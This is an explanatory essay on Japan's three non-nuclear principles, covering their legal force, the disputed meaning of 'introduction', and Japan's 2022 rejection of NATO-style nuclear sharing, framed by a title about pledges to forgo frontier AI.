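# Challenges to Japan's non-nuclear principles since 2022, and what they imply for a pledge to forgo frontier AI

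## The three non-nuclear principles and what makes each one binding

The three non-nuclear principles are Japan's policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, not producing them and not allowing them into Japanese territory. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato set them out in the Diet, Japan's parliament, in December 1967, and Japanese governments have repeated them ever since. Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. It also has the reactors, engineers and plutonium to build nuclear weapons, so the principles are a case in which a state has long declined a powerful technology within its reach. That record is relevant to how long a state would keep a promise to forgo frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and the training runs that produce them) once it felt threatened.

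The three non-nuclear principles differ greatly in legal force. A treaty and a statute bar Japan from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, but only Diet resolutions and the commitments of successive cabinets keep it from letting an ally bring nuclear weapons in. By November 2026, Sanae Takaichi's government was considering a written emergency exception to that part of the policy.

### Sato's statement and the return of Okinawa

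China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, setting off an argument in Japan over whether it should have such weapons too. Sato became prime minister a month later. His main aim was to recover Okinawa, the southern islands that the United States had governed since the war and where it kept nuclear weapons. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, anti-nuclear feeling was rising, and many people, including members of Sato's own Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), objected to taking the islands back with the weapons still there. Sato needed the islands returned without them, and a general rule that no nuclear weapons could be in Japan gave him a standard that Okinawa would have to meet.

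On 11 December 1967, Prime Minister Sato told the Budget Committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house, that he had to keep Japan safe under principles of "not possessing, not producing and not permitting the introduction of nuclear weapons". This is the official English translation in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*. The ministry's version also has Sato using the name "Three Non-Nuclear Principles" that day, but this seems to be a later edit. *日本社会党による国会質問の一側面* (篠原 2019), a study of how the Socialist Party questioned Sato in the Diet, dates the first use of the phrase by any prime minister to 30 January 1968.

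Early in 1968 Sato made the three principles part of a wider nuclear policy. Japan would also promote peaceful nuclear power, work for global disarmament, and rely on the US nuclear deterrent. It would keep the principles as long as these other policies guaranteed its security, which made the pledge conditional almost from the start.

Sato took the pledge to Washington in November 1969. Paragraph 8 of the communiqué, which 

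*Joint Statement of Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato and U.S. President* (1969), which "The World and Japan" Database reproduces in full, records the exchange over Okinawa. Sato explained the Japanese people's feeling against nuclear weapons and the policy that followed from it. President Richard Nixon assured him that the handover of Okinawa would be consistent with that policy, "without prejudice" to the US position on prior consultation, the procedure by which the United States asks Japan before making certain changes to its forces there. Nixon therefore agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on Okinawa but kept the right to raise the issue with Japan later.

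The lower house adopted the principles on 24 November 1971, six months before the handover of Okinawa. Okinawa Prefecture's *沖縄の米軍基地問題に関する主な国会決議・閣議決定*, a collection of official decisions on the US bases, reproduces the resolution. The house called on the government to observe the three principles and to make clear, by suitable measures, that no nuclear weapons were in Okinawa at the handover and that none would come in afterwards. In a second paragraph, it asked for an early reduction of the bases.

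国家安全保障戦略WT's *非核三原則について* (2022), a briefing by the former foreign minister Katsuya Okada, lists later resolutions passed by the foreign affairs committees of both houses in 1976 and by plenary votes in 1978 and 1982. Okada classes them all as *kokuze* (settled national policy) resolutions. The upper house's resolution of 24 May 1978, reprinted in Nippon Ishin no Kai's *外交関係・国際関係（戦後処理関係を除く。）に係る本会議決議*, states that Japan, as the only country to have suffered atomic bombing, holds to the principles as *kokuze*.

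A Diet resolution is not a law, and no court will enforce one against a cabinet. But prime ministers in the 1970s spoke as though the resolution bound their successors. *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'*, from Japan Press Weekly, the Communist Party's English-language publication, collects their statements. Takeo Miki said in 1975 that future cabinets must not alter the principles. Takeo Fukuda compared them to the constitution in February 1978, but said more carefully in March that any future government must defend them as long as the resolution is in place.

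Fukuda's condition is less demanding than it sounds, because a cabinet could change course by leaving the 1971 resolution in place and reinterpreting what observing it means. The Diet would find it hard to withdraw the resolution itself. Kono (2020), in *Ruling and opposition party lawmakers representing Hiroshima kick off deliberations*, describes how lawmakers take a draft on nuclear weapons from party to party seeking consent, and how the LDP's caution was enough to stop one in 2015. Opposition parties could probably block a motion to repeal the 1971 text in the same way.

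### Not possessing

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, backs the ban on possession. Under Article 2, members that are not nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to make or otherwise acquire them.

Japan was slow to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It signed on 3 February 1970, a month before the treaty took effect, despite strong objections at home. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *我が国の取組み*, critics complained that the treaty did not clearly oblige the nuclear powers to disarm and gave no security guarantee to states without nuclear weapons. They also objected to its unequal treatment of civilian nuclear power, its long duration, and the absence of China and France. The government answered partly that nearly a hundred countries had signed, and that if Japan held back, others might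 suspect it of planning to build a bomb.

Ratification took another six years. The Foreign Ministry was still assessing the arguments for it in January 1975, according to an internal record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975). The official Japanese text, in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *核兵器の不拡散に関する条約* (1976), is dated 8 June 1976. Japan therefore had no treaty in force against possessing nuclear weapons for more than eight years after Sato's statement.

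Article 10 of the treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The member must notify the other members and the UN Security Council and give its reasons, so it can't leave quietly.

Some Japanese leaders have argued that the constitution does not ban nuclear weapons, even though Article 9 renounces war and Sato invoked the "Peace Constitution" in 1967. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi held in 1957 that Article 9 did not itself prohibit them. Shinzo Abe, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, and his superior Yasuo Fukuda argued along similar lines in 2002, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Government official avows review of 3 Non-nuclear Principles*. Fukuda maintained that Japan could legally possess small nuclear bombs. His claim may be right as a reading of the constitution, but it leaves out the treaty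 and the law on atomic energy.

### Not producing

That law is the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, twelve years older than the principles. It allows Japan to research, develop and use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. The restriction bears most directly on production, because it covers all the work that leads to a bomb. It also counts against possession, since a weapon in Japanese hands would be a use of nuclear energy.

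Production is also the only ban that inspectors check, under an arrangement described in the Office for Atomic Energy Policy's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Japan accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material it holds from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that its work in 2025 had found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. Japan also has a policy of holding no plutonium without a specific purpose, and in 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission pledged to reduce the stockpile.

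Japan nevertheless has nuclear latency, meaning that it has built no nuclear weapons but could do so fairly quickly with civilian technology and material. According to the Office for Atomic Energy Policy, at the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tons of plutonium already separated from spent fuel, with 9.9 tons in Japan and the rest in Britain and France.

### Not permitting introduction

Neither the NPT nor the Atomic Energy Basic Act contains the non-introduction principle. Article 2 of the NPT concerns the transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, to a non-nuclear state. If the United States put its own warheads in Japan and kept control of them, there would be no such transfer, at least on the reading that NATO members rely on for their nuclear-sharing arrangement. The Act regulates Japan's own use of nuclear energy, which on its face does not include a US warhead aboard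 a US ship.

Adnkronos' *Japan Reaffirms Commitment to Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara rejected nuclear sharing as unacceptable under the principles "and domestic laws". Under nuclear sharing, a non-nuclear state's forces train to deliver an ally's nuclear weapons. Kihara was probably referring to the Basic Act, whose peaceful-purposes rule plausibly covers Japanese pilots who train to drop nuclear bombs. The rule is much harder to apply to a nuclear-armed US submarine that docks in a Japanese port for two days, so the Act gives the non-introduction principle little legal support where it is most needed.

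The security treaty with the United States gives Japan a say in whether US forces bring in nuclear weapons, but does not ban them. In notes that Kishi exchanged with US Secretary of State Christian Herter in 1960, the two governments agreed to consult before any major change in the equipment of US forces in Japan. Both treated the introduction of nuclear weapons as such a change, but nothing in the notes obliges Japan to refuse it.

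That leaves the resolutions and the cabinet's own documents. The current cabinet document is the Cabinet Secretariat's *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022), which includes the sentence "Japan will adhere to the basic policy of … observing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles". The omitted words concern a defence-only posture and not becoming a military power that threatens others. The strategy is one of the three security documents that the National Security Council decided and the cabinet approved on 16 December 2022, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Strategic Documents of National Security and Defense*. The Diet did not vote on the strategy and does not need to vote on its revision, which is due by the end of 2026.

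| Principle | What holds it in place | What it would take to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Not possessing | NPT, ratified in 1976; Atomic Energy Basic Act; Diet resolutions; 2022 National Security Strategy | Withdrawal from the NPT on three months' notice; an amendment to the Act by both houses; a new cabinet decision |
| Not producing | NPT and IAEA safeguards; Atomic Energy Basic Act; Diet resolutions; 2022 National Security Strategy | Withdrawal from the NPT and an end to inspections; an amendment to the Act by both houses; a new cabinet decision |
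| Not permitting introduction | Diet resolutions; 2022 National Security Strategy; statements by prime ministers and ministers | A cabinet decision to reword the strategy, or a new government answer in the Diet about what the principle covers |

The bottom right-hand cell describes things that one cabinet can do by itself, and ministers have already used the second method. In March 2010, Okada said in reply to a question in committee that the government of the day would decide in an emergency whether to allow a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed US ship. Takaichi was sceptical of this same principle, non-introduction, before she became prime minister, according to Adnkronos' *Japan May Consider Review of 3 Nonnuclear Principles*. A cabinet that rewords the principle may face a political penalty at the next election, and the size of that penalty depends on who objects.

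### What counts as introduction

Japan and the United States have never agreed on what the non-introduction principle covers. The Japanese phrase, *mochikomasezu*, means roughly "not letting them be brought in". For more than half a century, Japanese governments have said that it covers port calls by nuclear-armed ships and stopovers by nuclear-armed aircraft, as well as weapons stationed on land. The United States takes "introduction" to mean placing weapons ashore, and counts visits by ships and aircraft as "entry", which needs no prior consultation. The two governments wrote this distinction into a 1960 record that stayed secret until a Japanese inquiry confirmed it in 2010.

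Suppose a US warship carrying nuclear weapons had called at Yokosuka in the 1970s. Under Japan's interpretation of "introduction", the United States would have needed Japan's consent, but under the US interpretation there was nothing to consult about, so the United States would not have made a request. Japan could not have found out by asking, because US policy was (and is) neither to confirm nor to deny the presence of nuclear weapons on a particular ship. Japanese prime ministers told the Diet that since the United States had not requested consultation, no weapons had come in, but this follows only if both governments mean the same thing by "introduction".

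The wording of the pledge stayed the same for decades, while its scope was in dispute and no one could check whether Japan was keeping it. Counting how often prime ministers repeated the principles would reveal neither problem.

The dispute subsided after 1991, when the United States removed shorter-range, tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and aircraft. Okada's paper gives several reasons why it could return. A strategic submarine or bomber might need to make an emergency stop in Japan, or Washington might change its policy on tactical weapons. More ships and aircraft may also carry missiles that take either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, which would make it impossible to tell from the outside which kind had arrived. Okada says it was irresponsible of the governing party to leave the disagreement unresolved.

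Okada also finds problems in Japan's own position. To hold the United States to the broad reading, Japan would need the US to abandon its policy of neither confirming nor denying. Even then, consultation would mean little if Japan always refused. Japan also officially holds that foreign warships permanently armed with nuclear weapons have no right of innocent passage (the right under the law of the sea to cross another state's territorial waters peacefully), and that it will in principle refuse them passage. Okada doubts that Japan can enforce this and asks whether international law allows it.

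The government's English wording has not made the policy clearer. In an October 2011 message included in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Examples of Announcements made by the Government of Japan*, Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda described the policy as not permitting the "entry" of nuclear weapons into the country. In the American sense of the word, this rules out the port calls that the United States thought it was free to make. "Entry" was probably just a translator's choice.

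### Relying on weapons that Japan will not admit

Japan has no nuclear weapons of its own but relies on US extended deterrence, commonly called the nuclear umbrella. The United States promises to deter attacks on Japan by threatening retaliation, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This works only if potential attackers believe that an American president would risk nuclear war to defend an ally. The ally must believe it too, or it will look for other protection.

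The 2022 strategy puts this promise in the item after its sentence on the three non-nuclear principles. There the Cabinet Secretariat describes the alliance, "including the provision of extended deterrence", as the cornerstone of Japan's security policy. According to a commentary in The Japan Times (2023), the companion National Defense Strategy relies partly on making an invasion fail and partly on the threat of US punishment, with nuclear weapons at its core. The government has stayed out of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons because, as Kono reported, it and the LDP were too attached to US deterrence to favour ratification.

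Critics on both sides find this incoherent. Opponents of nuclear weapons argue that a country protected by them has weak standing to ask others to give them up. On the other side, Takaichi, then the LDP's policy chief, said in 2022 that some people argue US nuclear weapons should not even be allowed to cross Japanese waters or airspace. She thought this amounted to saying that the deterrent does not work at all.

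Her complaint goes too far, because missiles based in the United States and submarines in the open ocean can threaten retaliation for an attack on Japan without coming near a Japanese port. The US nuclear umbrella has broadly worked this way since 1991. Japan's position is consistent as long as weapons kept elsewhere can protect it. That position comes under strain if the United States wants to use Japanese ports or airfields for nuclear-armed ships or aircraft, or if Japanese leaders stop believing that distant weapons are enough. Under Sato's 1968 formula, the principles depend on other policies, including the US deterrent, keeping Japan safe, so a government that has lost confidence in the deterrent can cite his condition as grounds for reopening them.

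## Nuclear sharing: what it is and why Japan rejected it in 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, former prime minister Shinzo Abe suggested on television that Japan should discuss nuclear sharing. Under this arrangement, the United States would permanently station nuclear bombs in Japan and keep custody of them, which would openly conflict with the non-introduction principle. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida rejected the idea the next day, and his party had dropped it by April.

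Kishida gave legal reasons for rejecting nuclear sharing, and the memory of Hiroshima was also a strong influence. But the LDP did hold the discussion that Abe wanted, with security experts present, and almost everyone there concluded that sharing was a poor way to defend Japan.

### How NATO's arrangement works

The United States sent its first nuclear warheads to Europe in September 1954. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, NATO agreed to stockpile American warheads on allied territory for allied forces to use in a war. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, reports that the United States gave the allies missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads, supplied kits that let their fighter-bombers carry atomic bombs, and trained their crews. The United States kept custody of the warheads.

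That custody was weak at first. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, recount how a committee of the US Congress found in 1960 that some allies could have launched the weapons by themselves, especially those on aircraft standing ready for take-off. President John F. Kennedy temporarily stopped sending weapons to the allies. From 1962 the United States introduced coded locks, known as permissive action links, to prevent unauthorised use. (The security expert Bruce Blair later claimed that the code was 00000000 until 1977.)

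The US nuclear stockpile in Europe peaked in 1971 at more than 7,000 weapons, including missiles and naval weapons. Only one type remains, the B61-12, a guided bomb that fighter aircraft can carry. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are 100 to 120 of them, and the Federation of American Scientists gives the same total for 2026. For years the United States has kept its bombs at six bases: Kleine Brogel in Belgium, Büchel in Germany, Aviano and Ghedi in Italy, Volkel in the Netherlands and Incirlik in Turkey. It may recently have also sent some to Lakenheath in England.

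Kleine Brogel is a typical case. It has an estimated 10 to 15 bombs in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters. A US Air Force unit, the 701st Munitions Support Squadron, guards and maintains them. Belgium supplies the base, the F-16 fighters that would carry the bombs, and the pilots. A stockpile agreement between the two governments covers storage, custody, security and release, and a classified technical agreement between their armed forces sets out the procedures. The pilots practise without live nuclear weapons in an annual exercise, Steadfast Noon, which involved 71 aircraft from 14 countries in 2025.

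Suppose NATO wanted a Belgian aircraft to drop one of these bombs. The allies would first discuss the strike, if they had time. The US president would then have to authorise it. The American squadron would hand the bomb to the Belgian air force, and a Belgian pilot would take off with it. Belgium could refuse to send its aircraft, but it could not use the bomb without the president's authorisation.

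The allies' main forum is the Nuclear Planning Group, which they founded in 1966. Every NATO member except France belongs to it, including the many that host no nuclear weapons. According to NATO, the group develops nuclear policy and discusses planning, exercises and where to place forces, in peacetime and in crises.

It is less clear how much say the group would have over the use of the weapons. Under guidelines the allies agreed in Athens in 1962, the United States would consult them before using nuclear weapons if time permitted. A later procedure gave special weight to the views of the country most directly affected, such as the one the aircraft would take off from. A 2022 NATO factsheet went further, stating that any nuclear mission requires the group's explicit approval and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues can't see why a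 British prime minister would need to approve the use of American bombs. They also doubt that so many governments could agree during a war.

### Arrangements that resemble sharing

Several other arrangements involve an ally's nuclear weapons without being nuclear sharing. The United States kept nuclear weapons on Okinawa before 1972, but only American forces would have used them. The same is largely true today at Aviano, where American F-16s would carry the bombs. Turkey doesn't allow the United States to base fighter-bombers permanently at Incirlik, so American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the weapons.

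A port call is briefer and gives the host no part in delivery. In 2023 the US ballistic-missile submarine USS *Kentucky* visited Busan in South Korea, bringing American nuclear weapons into the country for the first time since 1991. Consultation requires no weapons on the ally's territory.

| Arrangement | Where the weapons are in peacetime | Who would deliver them | Who decides on use | Effect on Japan's principles |
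|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sharing | In the host state | The host's aircraft and pilots | The US president, though the host can withhold its aircraft | Breaks non-introduction; Japan's government also cites the Atomic Energy Basic Act |
| Basing without a host role | In the host state | US forces | The US president | Breaks non-introduction |
| Port call by a nuclear-armed ship | Aboard the ship, in port for a few days | US forces | The US president | Breaks non-introduction as Japan reads it |
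| Consultation | Outside the ally's territory | US forces | The US president, after hearing the ally | None |
| National arsenal | Under the state's own control | Its own forces | Its own government | Breaks non-possession and non-production |

Under nuclear sharing, a host country's only power over the weapons' use is to withhold its help. Japanese reporting in 2022 often called this "joint control", which wrongly suggests that Japan would have an equal say in whether to fire. The power to withhold help is useful to a host that fears the United States will be reckless, but Abe and his supporters were more afraid that the United States would do nothing.

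### The debate of February and March 2022

Abe had left office in 2020 but still led the LDP's largest faction. On a Fuji Television programme, he acknowledged that Japan had signed the NPT and had its three non-nuclear principles. But he said Japan should not treat discussion of what keeps the world safe as "a taboo", The Japan Times (2022) reported. He described NATO's arrangement and said many Japanese people probably didn't know about it, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Should Discuss NATO-Like Nuclear Weapons Sharing, Abe Says*. He also said Japan should keep the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons.

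Abe's main example was Ukraine, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It gave them up in return for the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect its sovereignty and assure its security. Abe suggested that Russia might not have invaded if Ukraine had kept some of the weapons.

On 28 February an opposition member, Maiko Tajima, asked Kishida about this in the upper house's budget committee. Kishida, whose constituency is in Hiroshima, replied that sharing was unacceptable for a country that upheld the three non-nuclear principles (Nakagawa and Higuchi, 2022, *Prime Minister Kishida rejects nuclear-sharing option*). That same day the government's spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, warned that Belarus could now host nuclear weapons, having just dropped its constitutional commitment to remain free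 of them, and that this might cause further instability. The government could hardly have given that warning while considering the same step for Japan.

Not everyone in Kishida's party agreed with him. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tatsuo Fukuda, who chaired the LDP's General Council, insisted that the party must not avoid any debate, and Takaichi also favoured one. The defence minister, Nobuo Kishi, Abe's younger brother, sided with Kishida, as did the leader of Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner. The Lowy Institute suspects that Kishi was following the prime minister's line rather than his own convictions.

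The Japan Innovation Party (Ishin), then in opposition, took up Abe's idea in early March, calling for a debate on nuclear sharing and a review of the three non-nuclear principles. The next day, after strong criticism, it dropped the demand for a review but kept the call for a debate. Evidently it was much safer to propose discussing sharing than changing the principles, even though Japan could not have adopted NATO's system without changing them. Ishin returned to the subject in 2026, when it was in government.

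Kishida set out his objections more fully in a written interview that the Hiroshima newspaper Chugoku Shimbun published on 6 March. *Prime Minister Kishida, in Chugoku Shimbun interview, stresses adherence* (Higuchi, 2022) reports that he took sharing to mean that the host country has American weapons on its territory and equips its own aircraft to use them if necessary. He ruled this out, citing both the non-nuclear principles and the Atomic Energy Basic Act. Citing the Act made his refusal harder to reverse, since only the Diet can amend the Act.

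Kishida was less firm about whether others could discuss nuclear sharing. When Rui Matsukawa, a member of Abe's faction, questioned him in the upper house on 10 March, he repeated that the government would not debate it, but he accepted that the parties were already doing so and called a national debate "conceivable" (Yamamoto, 2022, *In upper house budget committee, Prime Minister stresses adherence*). Shinkun Haku of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party wanted him to rebuke the ruling party's senior figures. Kishida declined, saying he had already made the government's position clear.

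The LDP held its own discussion with security experts in mid-March. Afterwards Hiroyuki Miyazawa, who headed the party's defence division, said almost everyone had agreed that nuclear sharing was not appropriate for Japan. The party did not mention nuclear sharing in its April proposals for a new national security strategy, and the cabinet kept the three non-nuclear principles in the strategy it adopted in December.

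The Stimson Center's *Japan's Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance*, which draws on 2023 interviews with Japanese officials and military officers, concludes that the debate ended quickly mainly because the public showed little interest in abandoning Japan's non-nuclear status. This is probably only part of the explanation, because polls in March 2022 found majorities in favour of discussing nuclear sharing. The experts' advice also gave LDP members who had no moral objection to nuclear weapons a practical reason to drop the idea.

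That weakens the 2022 decision as evidence that the pledge is durable. Kishida upheld the principles under pressure, but few specialists supported the proposal he rejected. We can't infer from his refusal what a Japanese government would do if most specialists recommended a change.

### Ishiba's attempt to reconcile sharing with the principles

On 15 February 2023, Shigeru Ishiba, a former LDP secretary-general, urged Kishida in the lower house's budget committee to consider nuclear sharing because of the tense situation around Japan. He argued that Japan could introduce sharing without violating the three non-nuclear principles, according to *Prime Minister Kishida reiterates that government will not discuss nuclear sharing* (Higuchi, 2023). Kishida again cited the principles and the Atomic Energy Basic Act, and said the government was not considering a discussion of sharing.

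Ishiba's claim could be true in two ways. Japan might join in nuclear planning and decisions while all the weapons stayed abroad, as NATO members without bombs on their territory already do. This would respect the principles, but it amounts to closer consultation, which Kishida did not oppose. Or Japanese aircraft might train to carry American bombs stored somewhere like Guam. No weapons would enter Japan in peacetime, but the training would probably break the Act. The pilots would also have to collect the bombs in a crisis, when the base holding them might already be under attack.

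Ishiba returned to the idea in September 2024, shortly before he became prime minister. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, he called for an Asian version of NATO, which he said would have to consider American nuclear sharing or bringing nuclear weapons into the region. He pursued neither the alliance nor nuclear sharing in office. He left the Asian NATO out of his first policy speech, and in August 2025 he told the memorial ceremony in Hiroshima that Japan would uphold the three non-nuclear principles.

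Ishiba had little room to pursue nuclear sharing as prime minister. His coalition lost its lower-house majority within a month of his taking office, and it still depended on Komeito. Even so, he had argued for sharing for years and dropped it once he had the power to propose it. Takaichi's government has also rejected it.

### The argument for sharing

Supporters of nuclear sharing included former senior officials and military officers as well as politicians. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

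1. A state without nuclear weapons invites attack from one that has them.
2. Japan relies on an American promise to deter such attacks, and that promise is doubtful.
3. American weapons on Japanese soil, with Japanese aircraft to carry them, would make the promise more credible.
4. The gain in safety would exceed the cost.

Japan should therefore seek an arrangement like NATO's. The argument fails if any one of its four claims is wrong, and Japanese security experts had replies to most of them.

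### What Ukraine shows about giving up nuclear weapons

Ukraine's experience is weak support for the first claim. The warheads on its territory had belonged to the Soviet armed forces, and Moscow kept the means to launch them. To turn them into a deterrent, Ukraine would have had to take control of them despite Russian and American opposition, then maintain them during an economic collapse. Nobumasa Akiyama of Hitotsubashi University was among the Japanese experts who disputed the idea that Russia invaded because Ukraine had given them up. In *Reviewing the Role of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued against rushing into a debate on sharing during the crisis and called for a calm assessment of what nuclear weapons can and cannot do.

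Even if Abe was right that Ukraine made a mistake by giving up weapons that could have protected it, his example suggests that a threatened state should have its own arsenal rather than join a nuclear sharing arrangement. Under nuclear sharing, another country would control the weapons on Japan's soil, which is close to the position Ukraine was in before it gave its weapons up.

According to the Stimson Center, Abe also argued that Russia would not have invaded Ukraine if Ukraine had belonged to NATO. This is more plausible, but it supports joining alliances rather than hosting bombs. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all belong to NATO, border Russian territory and host no American nuclear weapons, and Russia has not invaded any of them. NATO told Russia in 1997 that it had no intention of storing such weapons in its newer member states. Japan already has a treaty that commits the United States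 to defend it, whereas the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine.

Supporters of nuclear sharing worried about North Korea and China at least as much as about Russia. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan reported that Abe's side gave those two countries' nuclear forces as its main reason for supporting sharing. Both can strike Japan with nuclear weapons, and Japan could not retaliate in kind by itself, so its safety depends heavily on the American promise to defend it.

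### Doubts about the American promise

Those doubts are reasonable. According to the Stimson Center, Donald Trump's transactional treatment of allies during his first term made Japanese officials wonder how long American commitment would last. President Joe Biden then ruled out sending troops to Ukraine even before the invasion, implying that Russia's nuclear weapons were the reason. If those weapons kept an American president from fighting Russia, a Japanese official might well ask whether China's would do the same. Officials were also unsure exactly what would trigger an American response.

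The comparison with Ukraine is limited because the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, whereas it has one to defend Japan and keeps tens of thousands of troops there. But doubts about whether a president would risk American cities for an ally are older than the war in Ukraine, and no arrangement between allies can remove them entirely. These doubts grow as China and North Korea build more missiles that can reach those cities.

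### Whether bombs in Japan would make it more credible

Koichi Hamada, an economist who had advised Abe, compared nuclear sharing to borrowing a stick. In Asialink's *Should Japan have a nuclear-sharing agreement?*, he argued that a country once beaten with a stick may still carry one to prevent another beating, and that Japan could have nuclear deterrence without becoming a nuclear power. But someone who borrows a stick can swing it, whereas under NATO's arrangement the United States would keep the bomb until its president released it. A president too afraid of Chinese retaliation to fire a missile from a submarine would have the same reason not to release a bomb in Japan, since the retaliation might well be the same.

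Supporters have better arguments than Hamada's. One is that an enemy attacking Japan would have to attack American nuclear weapons and the Americans guarding them, which would make it hard for the United States to stay out of the war. This is a serious argument for a country like Estonia, which hosts few American forces. But an attacker would already have to deal with large American bases in Japan, so a vault of bombs and a few dozen more guards would add little.

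Another argument is that a small bomb on a fighter aircraft is a more believable threat than a strategic missile, because a president could use it without starting an all-out nuclear war. But the bomb does not have to be based in Japan, since the American B-2 bomber can also carry the B61-12 from American territory, and submarines can launch missiles from the open sea. A fighter flying from Japan would have to cross the sea and get through Chinese or North Korean air defences to drop its bomb.

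Distant weapons seem to lack visibility more than anything else. NATO calls its sharing arrangements a "visible manifestation of the transatlantic link", and nobody can see a submarine on patrol. The United States has found ways around this in Europe. Kristensen and colleagues found that its ballistic-missile submarines have made ten public appearances in European ports and waters since 2015. In June 2024 one surfaced off Norway, and Norwegian officials posed for photographs on top of its missile tubes. American bombers also fly close to Russia, often with allied aircraft. Japan can accept bomber flights near its territory without weakening the non-introduction principle, but a nuclear-armed submarine in a Japanese port would break it.

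Even if submarines and bombers are good enough, the United States has largely political reasons for keeping bombs in Europe. The bombs were already there, and removing them would look like a retreat. Before 2022, the host countries were divided over keeping them. In January 2020 the Belgian parliament narrowly rejected a resolution to remove them, and in 2021 two of the three parties that formed Germany's next government campaigned for their removal. Russia's invasion of Ukraine largely ended those debates. Removing bombs that allies have relied on for decades may alarm them, but that doesn't show that installing new ones in Japan would do much to deter China.

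The strongest reason to want nuclear sharing may be that a country supplying aircraft and a base has a claim to know the nuclear plans and to influence them. But NATO also includes members that host no nuclear weapons in its Nuclear Planning Group. Finland took part in the group after joining NATO in 2023, even though its president had declared in November 2022 that the country would not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. Japan could ask for better access to American planning without hosting any bombs, and this is more or less what it did.

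### Fixed bases as targets

Japanese experts especially criticized the part of NATO's system that puts bombs and aircraft at allied bases, because of its effect on crisis stability. A crisis is stable when neither side expects to gain by striking first. Keeping bombs at a few known bases gives an adversary a reason to strike first, because an early enough attack can destroy them.

Suppose 15 American nuclear bombs were stored in vaults at an air base in Japan during a confrontation over Taiwan. China would know where the base was and has many missiles that could reach it within minutes, so its commanders would have an incentive to attack before the aircraft could take off. Japanese and American commanders would know this too, and would be under pressure to load the bombs or move them to other airfields. Either step would look to Beijing like preparation for a nuclear strike. Each side could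 end up attacking mainly because it feared that the other was about to.

A submarine on patrol doesn't create this pressure. China can't easily find it, so the United States doesn't need to use its missiles in a hurry.

American bases in Japan would probably be targets in any war over Taiwan, even without nuclear weapons, as supporters of nuclear sharing can point out. But storing nuclear bombs at a base would put the people living around it in greater danger. An attacker who wants to close a runway for two days can use conventional missiles, and can wait to see how the fighting develops. Destroying nuclear bombs in hardened underground vaults is more urgent and harder, so the attacker might be tempted to use nuclear weapons itself.

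Sharing would also have been slow and expensive to arrange. Japan already flies the F-35A, one of the fighters that can carry the B61-12, but the aircraft and crews would need nuclear certification, which can take months or years. The bases would need vaults, secure communications and quarters for American guards. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy at least 12 F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission from Marham air base, where NATO had installed 24 vaults in the 1990s. Even with those vaults already built, Kristensen and colleagues expect the base to need about a decade to become fully operational. Germany's estimate for modernising its Büchel air base has reached nearly 2 billion euros. A Japanese government that feared a war over Taiwan within five years would have gained little from choosing sharing in 2022, and would still have suffered the political damage.

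Japan's neighbours would have reacted well before any nuclear weapons arrived. China responded to Abe's remarks by urging Japan to respect the NPT and its own non-nuclear principles. The Stimson Center warns that China could use any Japanese move away from those principles to justify building more nuclear weapons, and that North Korea would exploit it too. This objection has limited weight because both countries are expanding their arsenals anyway. The objection about fixed targets is stronger because it holds whatever China's intentions are.

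The experts' case against NATO-style basing in Japan is convincing, but it does less to address the worry behind Abe's proposal. Someone who believes an American president would abandon Japan will not be reassured to hear that American submarines are hard to find. If that person also accepts that sharing leaves the decision to use the weapons with the president, the logical next step is for Japan to build its own bomb, which most supporters of sharing were trying to avoid.

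### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Sharing also raises a legal problem. Article 1 of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article 2 forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive them.

NATO defends nuclear sharing largely on historical grounds. Its members' arrangements predate the treaty negotiations, and NATO maintains that the treaty takes them into account. The record summarised by Kristensen and colleagues gives this some support. In 1966 the Soviet Union made clear that it did not object to consultation and planning within NATO, and the United States gave an assurance that it would never give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The two governments then wrote Articles 1 and 2 together, using wording that allowed NATO's existing arrangements to continue and met the Soviet demand that West Germany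 have no control over nuclear weapons.

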